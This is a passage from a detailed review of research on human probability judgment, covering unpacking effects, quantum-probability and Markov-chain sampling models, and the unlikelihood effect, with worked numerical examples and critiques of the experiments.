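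Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found a similar error in two studies. People very often rated "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts, in a pattern that looks like averaging. The studies ruled out one alternative explanation, that people take "A or B" to exclude cases where both are true. In John Fisk's 2002 experiments, the mean judgment was 0.73 for a likely event, 0.23 for an unlikely one, and 0.59 for "one or the other" (figures reproduced in Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018, *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'*). An equally weighted average would be 0.48, so if people were averaging, they gave more weight to the likely event.

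One difficulty in applying this evidence to unpacking is that the components of an unpacked event are mutually exclusive, and averaging seems to fit such events less well. Busemeyer and colleagues consider an event and its negation, such as "it will rain" and "it will not rain". If someone gives these probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, averaging with equal weights puts "it will rain or it will not rain" at 0.50, although it is certain to be true. They cite evidence that people make far fewer such errors when the two events are mutually exclusive, which averaging does not explain.

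The questions about causes of death are the other difficulty. "Death from a disease" concerns a class of deaths, so there is no individual patient for the causes to resemble. If people add when they think in frequencies, naming pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis should not have lowered the judgment, but it did. The homicide question also concerns causes of death, yet people gave the unpacked description the higher judgment. The distinction between similarity and frequency does not obviously explain why the two results differ. Replacement explains this more easily. "By an acquaintance or by a stranger" covers every homicide, while the list of diseases leaves heart disease and cancer in the catch-all, where people can neglect them. People may judge causes of death by how typical they seem even when they could think about frequencies. But then researchers need a way to tell, before seeing the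 results, which kind of judgment people are making.

### A quantum-probability account

Busemeyer and colleagues borrow the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain works by quantum physics, because they want a theory of probability in which thinking about one question can change the answer to the next. In their model, an arrow in an abstract space represents what a person has in mind, and each possible answer corresponds to a part of that space. The arrow casts a projection, much like a shadow, onto the part for "yes", and the projection is longer the closer the arrow lies to that part. The probability of "yes" is the square of the projection's length.

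Someone who judges "death from a disease" reaches that conclusion directly, while someone who judges the unpacked description reaches it by two indirect routes, one through the listed component and the other through everything else. In ordinary probability theory, the two indirect routes must add up to the same probability as the direct one, but in the quantum model they can differ from it by an amount called the interference term.

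To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the route through the listed component has a projection of length 0.3 and the other route one of length 0.6. For the unpacked description, the model squares each length and then adds, which gives 0.09 + 0.36, or 0.45. For the packed description, it combines the two projections before squaring, and the result depends on how far they point in the same direction:

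packed judgment = 0.45 + (2 × 0.3 × 0.6 × c)

Here c runs from 1, when the two projections point the same way, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. The term in brackets is the interference. If c is 0.25, the packed judgment is 0.54, so listing the component lowers the probability. If c is −0.25, the packed judgment is 0.36, so listing the component raises the probability. Over the full range of c, the packed judgment can be anything from 0.09 to 0.81.

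Busemeyer and colleagues assign negative interference to the homicide problem and positive interference to the disease question. They suggest that starting from an unlikely cause makes "disease" harder to reach than thinking of it directly. That is a reasonable description of the result, but they chose the sign of the interference after the results were known. The account would be more informative if researchers measured c separately, for instance from ratings of how similar the components seem, and used it to predict which lists would lower the judged probability.

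The published derivation also has a gap. It treats a death as certain to be a homicide whether or not a stranger was the killer. The theory requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1, so the unpacked description would always have a probability of 1. Positive interference would then push the packed description above 1, which is impossible. The numbers above avoid this because the two routes total less than 1, but the derivation would have to drop one of its steps to do the same.

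#### What the model rules out

The quantum model makes some risky predictions. Interference arises only between "incompatible" questions, which people cannot consider from a single point of view. If the questions are compatible, the interference term is zero and listing components should make no difference. Busemeyer and colleagues expect questions to become compatible as people gain experience with the combination of events, so the reversed unpacking effect should shrink with familiarity. The answers to incompatible questions should also depend on which question comes first. If listing familiar components lowered the judgment and order had no effect, that would count against the model. These predictions do not include the pattern that most needs explaining, which is that atypical components with little support are the ones that lower the judgment.

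Aerts, Beltran and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II*, raise two objections to the model. It assumes that everyone thinks about the component first and the whole event second, but the experiments do not ask participants to do so. They also argue that the standard quantum rules, applied consistently, cannot produce unpacking effects. They compare "a non-Democrat will win the next US presidential election" with "an Independent or a Republican will win". Both questions have the same alternative, a win for a Democrat. If the same state of mind and the same outcome always give the same probability, a Democratic win must be equally probable in both questions, so the two descriptions of a non-Democratic win must be equally probable too.

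Aerts and colleagues respond with a more general model, in which people's rule for choosing among answers can depend on the options they are given. This model accommodates the effects, but unless something limits how the rule may change from one wording to another, it is even harder to say which result would count against the model.

### Tests that would separate replacement from averaging

Varying the number of atypical components is one way to distinguish replacement from averaging. The table continues the earlier example with up to three atypical components, each with a support of 2. Under replacement, a person keeps only three components in mind, so each atypical component added replaces a typical one.

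| Atypical components listed | Replacement, strongest pushed out first | Replacement, weakest pushed out first | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Two | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Three | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

If people average the components, each unlikely one added to the list lowers the judged probability by less than the one before, because the typical components stay in the average. If unlikely components replace typical ones, the judged probability keeps falling steeply until no typical ones remain. Experimenters would have to keep the lists equally diverse, since a longer list of similar components might lower the judgment for a different reason. They would also need separate ratings of support, because otherwise some version of replacement could fit almost any curve.

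Listing every component gives a clearer contrast between adding and averaging, because the two rules then predict changes in opposite directions. Suppose an event has four components, with supports of 12, 10, 8 and 2, and people tend to overlook the last. A complete list makes them consider it without dropping any of the others. Their judged probability then rises from 0.50 to 0.52 if they add the supports, but falls to 0.44 if they average them.

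The trial problem comes close to this test. Its list was complete and named an outcome that people may well overlook, and the judged probability rose. If a hung jury seems less likely than a verdict of not guilty, averaging should have lowered that probability. But Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people solve the trial problem by adding frequencies, so they would not expect averaging. The test therefore needs a question that people answer by resemblance, such as which of a few occupations suits a person like Linda.

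Experimenters could also add the missing typical components to a list that has already lowered the judged probability. "Pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" would become "heart disease, cancer, stroke, pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease". If the original list lowered the judgment by making people overlook the major diseases, naming them should raise the judgment to at least the level given for the packed description. If people average across the listed causes, the three less likely ones would still lower the judgment.

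## Can sampling possibilities from memory produce effects in both directions?

Summing, replacement and averaging are rules for combining the support of components that a person already has in mind. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) models the earlier stage, in which the components come to mind. In this model, people think of possibilities one after another, each leading to the next, and a list changes the judgment by changing where the sequence starts. The judged probability of the event rises if the sequence starts from a likely component and falls if it starts from an unlikely one.

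### How one possibility leads to another

The researchers' running example is judging how likely it is that a gastrointestinal disease caused a patient's fever, nausea and fatigue. Even with only eight diseases to consider, there are 256 possible combinations, and nobody works through them all. In the model, people instead take a limited number of samples, using a procedure that statisticians call Markov chain Monte Carlo. It is a "chain" because each sample depends on the one before it.

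A person starts with one possibility, such as food poisoning, and then thinks of another that is usually close to it, such as stomach flu. She accepts the new possibility with probability

min[1, P(new) / P(old)]

where both probabilities take the symptoms into account. If the new possibility is more probable than the old one, she always moves to it. If it is a quarter as probable, she moves to it one time in four, and otherwise she stays with the old possibility and counts it again. She goes on like this until she runs out of time or effort. Her answer is the share of her samples that fall within the event.

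This procedure needs only the ratio of the two probabilities. Someone may sense that stomach flu is more likely than stomach cancer without being able to estimate either probability. Dasgupta and colleagues cite evidence that people judge relative probabilities better than absolute ones.

Each specific component listed in the question starts a chain of samples. If the question mentions "food poisoning, stomach flu or any other gastrointestinal disease", one chain starts from food poisoning and another from stomach flu, and the two share the available samples equally. For a packed description, the starting points are drawn at random from all the possibilities, and those that are more common before the symptoms are known are drawn more often. The catch-all doesn't start a chain, but the possibilities it covers count toward the event whenever a chain reaches them.

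### A worked example

Suppose there are five possibilities, arranged in a row so that each is close only to its neighbors. The event consists of a typical component, T, and an atypical one, A, so its true probability is 0.42.

| | T | M | R | N | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Part of the event? | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

At each step, the person thinks of the neighbor on the left or the right, each with probability one half. If a step would take her past either end of the row, she stays where she is.

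Someone who starts at T rarely leaves, because M is a quarter as probable as T. Her chance of moving there is 1/2 × 0.10/0.40, or 0.125. Someone who starts at A leaves half the time, because N is ten times as probable as A and she always accepts it. Once at N, her chance of returning to A at the next step is 1/2 × 0.02/0.20, or 0.05. The table gives the probability that she is thinking of a component of the event after each step.

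| Steps after the start | Started from T | Started from A |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Two | 0.828 | 0.275 |
| Three | 0.779 | 0.161 |
| Four | 0.740 | 0.125 |
| Average of the four | 0.806 | 0.265 |

If she reports the share of these four samples that fall in the event, her answer will average about 0.81 when she starts from T and 0.27 when she starts from A. If the packed description makes her start from one of the five possibilities at random, with the probabilities in the first table, her answer will average 0.42. Listing T therefore raises the judgment and listing A lowers it, even though A is part of the event. Starting from A lowers her answer because it leads to N and R, which are outside the event, while T is at the other end of the row.

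The size of the drop depends heavily on which possibilities are close to each other. If the next thought were equally likely to be any of the five, the averages would be 0.56 from T and 0.38 from A. Listing T would still raise the judgment, but listing A would lower it by only four percentage points.

Both effects fade as the number of samples grows. After 100 steps the averages are 0.46 from T and 0.38 from A, and after 1,000 steps both round to 0.42. In the long run the chain visits every possibility in proportion to its probability, wherever it started. Over the first four steps, starting at T gives the event about 1.5 more visits than its long-run share, and starting at A gives it about 0.6 fewer. These differences eventually level off at about 4.2 more and 3.8 fewer, so they affect the average much less over 1,000 samples than over a handful. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore predicted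 that both effects would be stronger when people had less time or attention.

The narrow interpretation and the sampling model both predict that listing scissors and a stapler will raise the judgment about the office worker. For shark attacks, the narrow interpretation predicts that listing them will change the judgment little, but the sampling model predicts that it will lower the judgment, because a shark attack is an improbable death and therefore a poor starting point for sampling.

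The model and support theory also make conflicting predictions about unpacking the alternative. Suppose people judge whether a patient has a respiratory disease, as opposed to "gastroenteritis, stomach cancer or any other gastrointestinal disease". If one chain samples possibilities for both sides, it starts from an unlikely gastrointestinal disease, soon leaves it, and often ends up at a respiratory one. Unpacking the alternative then raises the judged probability of a respiratory disease, whereas support theory predicts that it will fall or stay the same. Paul Windschitl and John Chambers had reported such an increase in 2004, when they presented people with implausible alternatives.

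### The experiments on objects in a scene

To test the model, the researchers used objects that appear together in everyday scenes, because ordinary people know such scenes well and the researchers could calculate the probabilities. They calculated these probabilities from a database of scenes in which people had labeled the objects by hand, and from a statistical model that finds groups of objects that tend to occur together, such as microwaves and toasters.

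Participants imagined that a friend was looking at a photo and mentioned one object in it, such as a pillow. They then judged how likely the photo was to also contain an object whose name starts with a given letter. The packed question asked about "any object starting with an A". One unpacked version listed an armchair, an apple and an alarm clock before the catch-all, and another listed an arch, an airplane and artichokes. Dasgupta and colleagues call these lists typical and atypical, but they chose the components by each one's probability given the object the friend mentioned. Their experiments therefore cannot separate typicality from probability, and "likely" and "unlikely" describe the lists better.

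| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Likely components, compared with packed | Unlikely components, compared with packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 20 seconds per question | Higher | Lower |
| 2 | 180 | 20 seconds, each list paired with two different visible objects | No significant difference | Lower |
| 3 | 62 | 5 seconds, with a bonus for speed | Higher | Lower |
| 4 | 69 | Three digits to remember while answering | Higher | Lower |

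Lists of unlikely components lowered the judged probability in all four experiments. In the second experiment, the same list was likely given one visible object and unlikely given another. For example, "a cup, a coffee maker" is likely for a photo with a sink and unlikely for a photo with a road, and the reverse is true of "a cabin, a crosswalk". The unlikely lists lowered the judged probability with either set of visible objects, so the words alone cannot explain the drop.

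A simpler explanation might be that people start from the probability of a listed item and adjust it too little, as they do with other numerical anchors. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that this could explain the drop but not the rise. A photo is less likely to contain a chair than to contain any object starting with C, so an answer too close to the chair's probability would be too low.

The results gave less support to the predictions about time and attention. The researchers expected both effects to grow under time pressure and when people had digits to remember. They split the answers in the third experiment into fast and slow ones. The rise from likely lists was greater among the fast answers, but the drop from unlikely lists was not significantly greater (p = .4). This comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the researchers did not assign participants to answer some questions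 quickly and others slowly. When people had digits to remember, the drop was larger than in the first experiment, but the rise was not significantly different.

Each kind of pressure therefore strengthened only one of the effects. The model makes it harder to explain why time pressure did not strengthen the reversed unpacking effect, because it attributes the drop in judged probability to people stopping sampling before the influence of the starting point has worn off.

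The best-fitting number of samples fell from 230 in the first two experiments to 170 under time pressure and 110 when people had digits to remember. The researchers also let the assumed number of hidden objects vary, and it fell from six to three and then to two. Because both numbers changed at once, the decline in samples is not good evidence that people sampled less.

### Carrying the first answer over to a second question

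If an unlikely list makes people underestimate an event, the underestimate might persist in a related question with no list. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) tested this with 84 people in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*. The first question was about objects starting with one letter, such as C, and was either packed or unpacked. The second was always packed and covered that letter and another, such as "C or R". *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) gives the mean answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the 78 people left after exclusions.

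| Form of the first question | Mean answer to the first question | Mean answer to the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Packed | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Likely components listed | 59.4 | 58.5 |
| Unlikely components listed | 31.4 | 46.4 |

The drop carried over to a second question that mentioned none of the listed objects, with people who had read about a cannon, a cow and a canoe giving answers about 10 points lower. The rise did not carry over in this comparison, but Dasgupta also reports a rise of 4.4 points and a drop of 7.9 points from a regression that allowed for differences between participants and between objects.

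This helps to interpret the earlier priming result, in which studying the word "horses" for a memory test had no effect on a later judgment. Those participants had no previous answer to reuse. Participants in the scene experiment had just estimated the probability of part of the new event, and if that estimate was too low, building on it would make the next one too low as well.

A second experiment, with 80 people, checked whether participants were just repeating a number close to their last answer. For half of the second questions, neither letter was the one they had just judged. If people were repeating numbers, changing the letters should have made no difference, but both effects carried over reliably only when the questions shared a letter. In a direct comparison with the packed question, the drop was significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in the predicted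 direction, but a regression on the second answers found a clear drop of 4.9 points.

In a third experiment, reported in Dasgupta's 2019 thesis, 100 people judged the same letter twice, with a different visible object each time. The rise carried over to the second judgment, but the drop did not. The team had explained the first result by suggesting that the rise fades after fewer samples than the drop, and this result suggests the opposite. The three experiments are good evidence that people build on related answers, but they don't establish which effect lasts longer.

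The second experiment also tested whether people reuse the individual possibilities they thought of or only the resulting estimate. If they reuse the estimate, remembering digits during the first question should increase the carry-over, because it should make that estimate more biased. If they reuse the possibilities, remembering digits during the second question should increase the carry-over, because people would think of fewer new possibilities to dilute the old ones. The overall effect was larger when people remembered digits during the first question (a standardized size of 0.80, compared with 0.56), which Dasgupta and colleagues take as evidence that people keep the estimate. This evidence is weak, since the rise that carried over was nearly the same in both cases, at 5.8 and 5.3 points.

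### Why typical lists raised these judgments

In the 2001 and 2004 studies, typical lists left the judgment roughly unchanged. Dasgupta and colleagues note that the 2004 study found an increase for one item, which listed a staple gun in a question about guns bought at a hardware store. Listing a staple gun may have widened people's idea of what counts as a gun, but listing an armchair and an alarm clock cannot widen the category of objects starting with A.

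They suggest that the time limit explains the difference. In their simulations of the scene task, the rise almost disappears before the drop does as the number of samples increases, so people with unlimited time might show only the drop. This explanation fits the general pattern, but the second scene experiment produced no rise even though it had the same 20-second limit as the first.

The kind of category may matter more. "European country" brings France and England to mind, so naming them adds little. "Object starting with an A" has no such stock examples. People have to search for something that starts with A and might be near a pillow, and they may easily miss the alarm clock. A likely list then helps, as naming a hung jury does in the trial problem. This would also explain why the second experiment found no rise, at least for the question about objects starting with B in a photo with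 a pillow. The likely list there was "a bed skirt, a bedspread", and most people would have thought of a bed without help.

The model can accommodate this explanation, depending on where the chain starts for a packed description. The stated rule allows the chain to start inside or outside the event, but Dasgupta and colleagues explain the drop by comparison with a chain that starts at random inside the event. In the five-possibility example, starting at T or A in proportion to their probabilities gives an average judgment of 0.78. Listing T would then raise the judgment only to 0.81, while listing A would still lower it to 0.27. This is close to the pattern from 2001 and 2004. People may start inside the event when its members come to mind easily and outside it when they don't, but nobody has measured where they start.

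### Whether random noise could explain the effect

Other models assume that people reason correctly about probability but make random errors along the way. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) propose that people estimate the probability of an event by counting the remembered episodes in which it happened, and that they misread each episode with a small probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

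P + d − 2dP

When d is 0.1, an event with a true probability of 0.42 gets an average estimate of about 0.44. Errors pull estimates toward 0.5 because the more common outcome has more episodes to misread.

This explains why separately judged components have large totals, without assuming that packed alternatives lose support. Four college majors with true probabilities of 0.25 would each get an estimate of 0.30, for a total of 1.20. For an event and its opposite, the errors cancel and the average total is 1, so the model does not explain totals below 1.

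The model cannot produce a typicality effect either. Packed and unpacked descriptions of the same event have the same P, so they should get the same average estimate whatever the list contains. Costello and Watts set out to explain other biases, and one could extend their model by giving each wording its own error rate. But as long as people read episodes correctly more often than not, errors can move an estimate toward 0.5 but not past it. In the first carry-over experiment, the mean answers were 59.4 with likely lists and 31.4 with unlikely ones. These are on opposite sides of 50, so no single true probability could produce both.

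### Sampling models since 2017

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, also start from the idea that people judge a probability by the share of their samples that fall in the event. A small sample often gives an extreme share, such as none out of four, so they propose that people adjust it toward the middle. If k of N samples fall in the event, the estimate is

(k + β) / (N + 2β)

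where β sets the strength of the adjustment. With a β of 1, one sample out of four gives an estimate of 2/6, or 0.33, instead of 0.25. For simple events, the average predictions are the same as those of the noise model, so this adjustment doesn't explain why an unlikely list lowers the judgment.

The two ideas are compatible, however, because the chain could determine which possibilities a person samples, and the adjustment could then turn their share into an answer. In the five-possibility example, with four samples and a β of 1, the average answers become 0.70 from T, 0.45 for the packed description and 0.34 from A. Both effects remain, but they are smaller. Samples from a short chain lean toward its starting point, so they don't fit the account in *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases*, which attributes bias to noise or a prior because random samples are not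 inherently biased.

In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) reintroduced samples that depend on one another in a model of estimates, choices, confidence and response times. A model of this kind could produce a typicality effect if a listed component set its starting point, but theirs was not built to explain unpacking.

It is also unclear how many samples people take. According to the University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project, which several of these researchers belong to, the variation in repeated judgments indicates that people take only a few. This seems hard to reconcile with the 230 samples in the scene experiments. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that many of the 230 repeat the same possibility, so the number of different possibilities is much smaller. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* notes that sampling models often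 need particularly large or small samples to reproduce an effect. Fitting a model to average answers alone is therefore weak evidence of how many samples people take.

Some independent evidence suggests that thoughts move in small steps. In work that the Warwick project summarizes, people learned arrangements of syllables and then tried to produce random sequences from them. They tended to choose neighboring syllables, as a local chain would, but they also avoided repetitions. This avoidance fits the sampling model less well, because in that model a likely component raises the judgment when a person counts it repeatedly. But people may have avoided repetitions because they were trying to sound random.

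Other results complicate the assumption about starting points. *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations* (2017) proposes that likely possibilities form separate patches with unlikely ones between them, and that people run several linked chains at once. Linked chains can move between patches more easily, so the starting point should matter less. In two experiments with 200 adults in total, the Warwick researchers also found that people's estimates shifted toward a number they had just considered if it was far from the estimate, but away from it if it was close. A starting point may therefore not always pull a judgment toward itself. A 2026 study by the group found that when people make risky choices, the outcomes they generate are a biased sample and successive thoughts depend on each other. This supports sequential sampling, but the study doesn't test whether the sequence begins with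 a component listed in a question.

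## What happens when each pathway is shown with its own small probability?

In the experiments described so far, people had to judge the probability of each listed component themselves, and many of the lists left important components in a catch-all category. *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) tested complete lists that gave the probability of every pathway. People rated the outcome as less likely when they saw these probabilities, even in experiments that also stated the correct total.

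Suppose a drug gives 20% of patients a headache by acting on one of three proteins. The first protein accounts for headaches in 12% of patients, the second in 5% and the third in 3%. The drug never acts on more than one protein in the same patient, so the pathways are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to 20%. The mean of the three probabilities is only 6.7%. The next table adds the pathways one at a time.

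| Pathways listed | Total probability of a headache | Mean of the listed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 12% and 5% | 17% | 8.5% |
| 12%, 5% and 3% | 20% | 6.7% |

Each new pathway makes a headache more likely but lowers the mean of the pathways' probabilities, so someone who judges the risk by the typical size of the numbers will think the drug is getting safer.

### The main experiments

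Karmarkar and Kupor recruited their participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In the first experiment, 376 people read about a newly discovered infection. All were told that every person had a 58% chance of getting it from a flea bite. One group read that 58% of people get it from the siphonaptera flea. A second group read the names of seven fleas that can cause it, without numbers. A third group read the same seven names, each with its own probability, such as 8%. The seven probabilities added up to 58%.

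Participants rated how likely people were to get the infection by moving a slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". The slider showed no numbers, but the researchers scored its position from 0 to 100. The mean rating was 56.2 for the group with a single flea, 61.1 for the group with seven names and 47.9 for the group that also saw the seven probabilities.

The table compares the single-pathway group with the group that saw several probabilities, in this experiment and five others.

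| Outcome | People analyzed | Stated total | Probabilities shown | Mean rating with one pathway | Mean rating with several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection from a flea bite | 376 | 58% | Seven fleas | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Effect of turmeric on the immune system | 454 | 70% | Six proteins, one of them at 67% | 76.3 | 71.6 |
| Headache from a medication, with a tiny second pathway | 308 | 70% or 70.001% | Two proteins, at 70% and 0.001% | 75.2 | 69.2 |
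| Allergic reaction to pollen | 400 | 86% | Two pollens, at 46% and 40% | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Headache from a medication | 601 | 58% | Nine proteins | 59.3 | 53.9 |
| Immune damage from too little vitamin B12 | 1,000 | None for the group with several pathways | 21 proteins, adding up to 96% | 79.3 | 54.3 |

(The third experiment used a scale from 0 to 10, converted here to 100. The first and fifth also had a group that saw pathways without numbers.)

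In the five experiments that stated the total, the rating fell by 5 to 8 points. In the vitamin experiment, it fell by 25. Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that this drop was larger because the total, 96%, was so high. A simpler explanation is that nobody told these participants the total, so they would have had to add up 21 small percentages. The vitamin result therefore can't show that people discount a total they already know.

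The groups that gave lower ratings also made different choices. In the vitamin experiment, 50.5% of the single-pathway group wanted to see where to buy the best vitamin B12, compared with 43.5% of the other group. A seventh experiment presented 511 people with a 74% chance of infection from fleas and let them order up to 10 grams of a protective lemongrass at a dollar a gram. Those who read about one flea ordered an average of 7.55 grams, and those who saw nine fleas, each with its own probability, ordered 6.85.

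### Adding a pathway

In the third experiment, one group read that a medication gives 70% of people a headache by acting on a protein. The other group read that it gives 70.001% of people a headache, 70% through one protein and 0.001% through another. The second group rated a headache as less likely, even though the probability they read was slightly higher.

The researchers also tested whether 70.001% lowered ratings simply because it looks odd. They showed 201 other people one of the two totals without any pathways, and the ratings did not differ significantly (72.7 for 70% and 74.4 for 70.001%), so the drop came from seeing the second pathway.

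The two groups judged outcomes with different probabilities, so this isn't strictly an unpacking effect. It is closer to the finding that people thought Linda was less likely to be "a journalist or a realtor" than to be a journalist. But those people had to decide how well each job suited Linda, while these participants could read the correct answer on the screen.

### The same list with and without numbers

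The group that saw only the names of the fleas gave a higher rating than the single-flea group, as support theory predicts. In the medication experiment, the mean rating was also higher for the names of the nine proteins alone (65.8) than for one pathway (59.3). Adding probabilities to the names lowered the mean rating by 13.2 points for the fleas and 11.9 for the proteins. Every group had read that the total was 58%, so neither the names nor the probabilities should have changed the ratings.

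These lists differ from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" in ways that limit the possible explanations. Few participants could have known which fleas or proteins were typical, so typicality is unlikely to explain the drop. The lists were also complete, so they couldn't have lowered the rating by making people overlook more probable pathways. This rules out replacement, the explanation that best fits the disease question. Averaging is still possible, but here people would be averaging their impressions of stated probabilities rather than the support they see for each component.

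Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that people roughly add pathways together when they have no numbers, and roughly average them when they do. They compare this with work by Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig on how people combine forecasts from two advisers. If both advisers call an event "likely", people conclude that it is very likely, but if both say 60%, people conclude 60%. Averaging the advisers' numbers is often sensible, because both are estimating the event's total probability. But the probability of each separate pathway is only part of the total, so averaging them gives the wrong answer.

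### The proposed mechanism and its rivals

Karmarkar and Kupor propose that seeing a low probability makes people think about why the outcome might not happen, and that these thoughts lower their overall impression. They do not claim that people calculate the mean. In the experiment with nine proteins, participants wrote down their thoughts before giving a rating, then marked each thought as being about why a headache was likely, why it was unlikely, or neither. The average share of "unlikely" thoughts was 16% in the group that saw the probabilities and 10% in each of the other two groups. A statistical analysis linked this share to the lower ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions may have suggested to participants what the study was about.

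They also tested several other explanations.

| Alternative explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People play down bad outcomes | Turmeric harmed the immune system for some participants and boosted it for others | The rating fell by 5.3 points for harm and 3.8 for benefit |
| People think that all the pathways must occur together | Participants had to confirm that turmeric acts on only one protein in each person | The rating still fell |
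| People assume that every detail they receive must matter | Participants read that some of the information might be irrelevant | The rating still fell |
| Several precise figures seem less believable | Participants rated the credibility of the information about the medication | The groups did not differ |
| A small number pulls the rating toward itself, whatever it refers to | The researchers varied whether a small probability had anything to do with the outcome | The rating fell only when it did |

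The first and last tests are the most informative, because wishful thinking should have raised the rating for a benefit, and an anchor usually affects judgments even when it is irrelevant. The turmeric test is less conclusive because participants confirmed the 70% total before they saw the separate probabilities. They may have understood the total then, but stopped paying attention to it when they saw six more numbers.

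### A few very low answers

Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, pursued that doubt by reanalyzing the original data and running six main experiments. They suspected that most people get the answer roughly right and a few get it badly wrong. A person might overlook the total and average the parts, which in the drug example gives 6.7% instead of 20%. Or she might read the parts as shares of the total, so that 12% means 12% of the 20% who get a headache. The parts then become 2.4%, 1% and 0.6%, which add up to 4%. Both answers are far too low, and no equally tempting mistake gives an answer that is far too high.

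The original data fit this suspicion fairly well. In the flea experiment, most people who saw seven probabilities gave ratings near 58, but a small group gave very low ones. The gap between the conditions was large at the 10th and 20th percentiles and disappeared higher up. The mean of the seven probabilities is 8.3%. If about one person in six gave a rating of 8.3 and everyone else answered like the single-flea group, the overall mean would be close to the 47.9 that Karmarkar and Kupor found.

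The evidence from people's written thoughts also depended on a minority of participants. Ingendahl and colleagues report that 77% listed no "unlikely" thoughts, and about 5% listed only "unlikely" thoughts. Without that 5%, the effect on ratings disappeared.

In their first experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues repeated the flea study with 192 people, asked them to explain their ratings, and found the effect again. Of those who saw one flea, 84% mentioned the 58% total in their explanation, compared with 61% of those who saw seven probabilities. Ratings did not differ reliably between the two conditions among people who mentioned the total, but the gap was very large among those who didn't. But people wrote these explanations after giving their ratings, so some may have been justifying an answer they had reached another way.

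#### Helping people to see the total

The team then tried two kinds of help. Some participants saw a pie chart of the probabilities. Others first worked out how many people own a car in a town where 8% own a Ford, 11% own a Honda and so on. The table gives the effect size as d, the difference between the group means in standard deviations.

| Scenario | Help | Size of the effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
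| Fleas | None | 0.70 |
| Fleas | Pie chart | 0.23 |
| Fleas | Addition problem first | 0.00 |
| Vitamin B12, with no stated total | None | 1.39 |
| Vitamin B12, with no stated total | Pie chart | 0.87 |
| Pollen | None | 0.85 |
| Pollen | Addition problem first | 0.37 |

The three flea results come from separate experiments run within days of each other, so the comparison between them is not randomized. For the vitamin and pollen scenarios, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive help or not, and the help reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

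When Ingendahl and colleagues asked participants in the vitamin experiment for the sum of the 21 probabilities, only eight gave the correct figure of 96%, and 76 said 100%. A pie chart shows how the parts relate to each other, but readers can't easily work out the total from it if the total isn't stated.

The pollen result is harder to attribute to misunderstanding. It involved only two numbers, the text stated the 86% total, and the effect persisted among people who remembered the total and had solved the addition problem. Part of the effect may come from people imagining that someone could be allergic to both pollens. If the two allergies were independent, the chance of having at least one would be 1 − (0.54 × 0.60), or about 68%. The text described the second probability as "an additional 40%", which should rule out counting any overlap twice, but some participants may have missed that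 wording.

Ingendahl and colleagues also tested whether people misread the question. In a supplementary experiment, they asked separately how likely people were to get the infection from a specific flea and how likely they were to get it from any flea. Seeing the separate probabilities strongly lowered the first answer but had no effect on the second. This suggests that some people in the original experiments were answering a question about one flea. But asking both questions draws attention to the difference between them, which may have kept people from misreading the second.

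They conclude that the effect is real but at least partly due to a few people who have trouble with the numbers. They do not rule out other causes, including the one that Karmarkar and Kupor proposed. The separate probabilities might also change what people mean by "extremely likely" on a scale without numbers. In that case, a person could believe the 58% and still set the slider lower. Several participants complained that they had aimed for 58 and missed because the slider had no markings.

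### Risks of different outcomes

A similar pattern appears when the listed probabilities belong to different harms. Khan and Kupor (2017) found in *Risk (Mis)Perception* that a drug that could cause seizures seemed less threatening when it could also cause congestion and fatigue. Travel insurance that covered serious injury was less attractive when it also covered minor ailments.

*Misperception of Multiple Risks in Medical Decision-Making* (Mourali and Yang, 2023) reports eight studies, with a total of 5,152 people, in which adding a low-risk item to a high-risk one reduced the overall perceived risk. Mourali and Yang propose that people first sort the numbers into categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk", and then average the categories. In one study from their presentation *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, participants judged a medication with a 30%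 chance of abdominal cramps. For some, it also had a 1% chance of blurry vision, and for others that chance was 35%. On the researchers' account, the 1% risk counts as "low" and pulls the average down, while the 35% risk doesn't because it counts as "high", like the risk of cramps.

Averaging categories could explain why a probability of 0.001% had any effect on the rating for headaches. The pollen ratings are harder to explain this way, since 46% and 40% would probably fall into the same category. Both might still count as "moderate" beside an 86% total, but that explanation requires an independent way to set the boundaries between categories.

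Side effects also differ from pathways to a single outcome. Cramps and blurry vision differ in severity and can occur together, so no single percentage is the correct overall risk. Still, adding a side effect can't make an otherwise identical drug safer. These studies support the idea that people average risks, but they don't show how people treat several causes of one outcome.

### How health messages should present causes

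Some public health messages already list probabilities separately, a format that lowers ratings of the total likelihood. A fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health, for example, gave separate probabilities of having genes associated with Alzheimer's disease but no total. Karmarkar and Kupor used its wording in a study, and participants who read it estimated a lower total likelihood than those who read a version with only the total.

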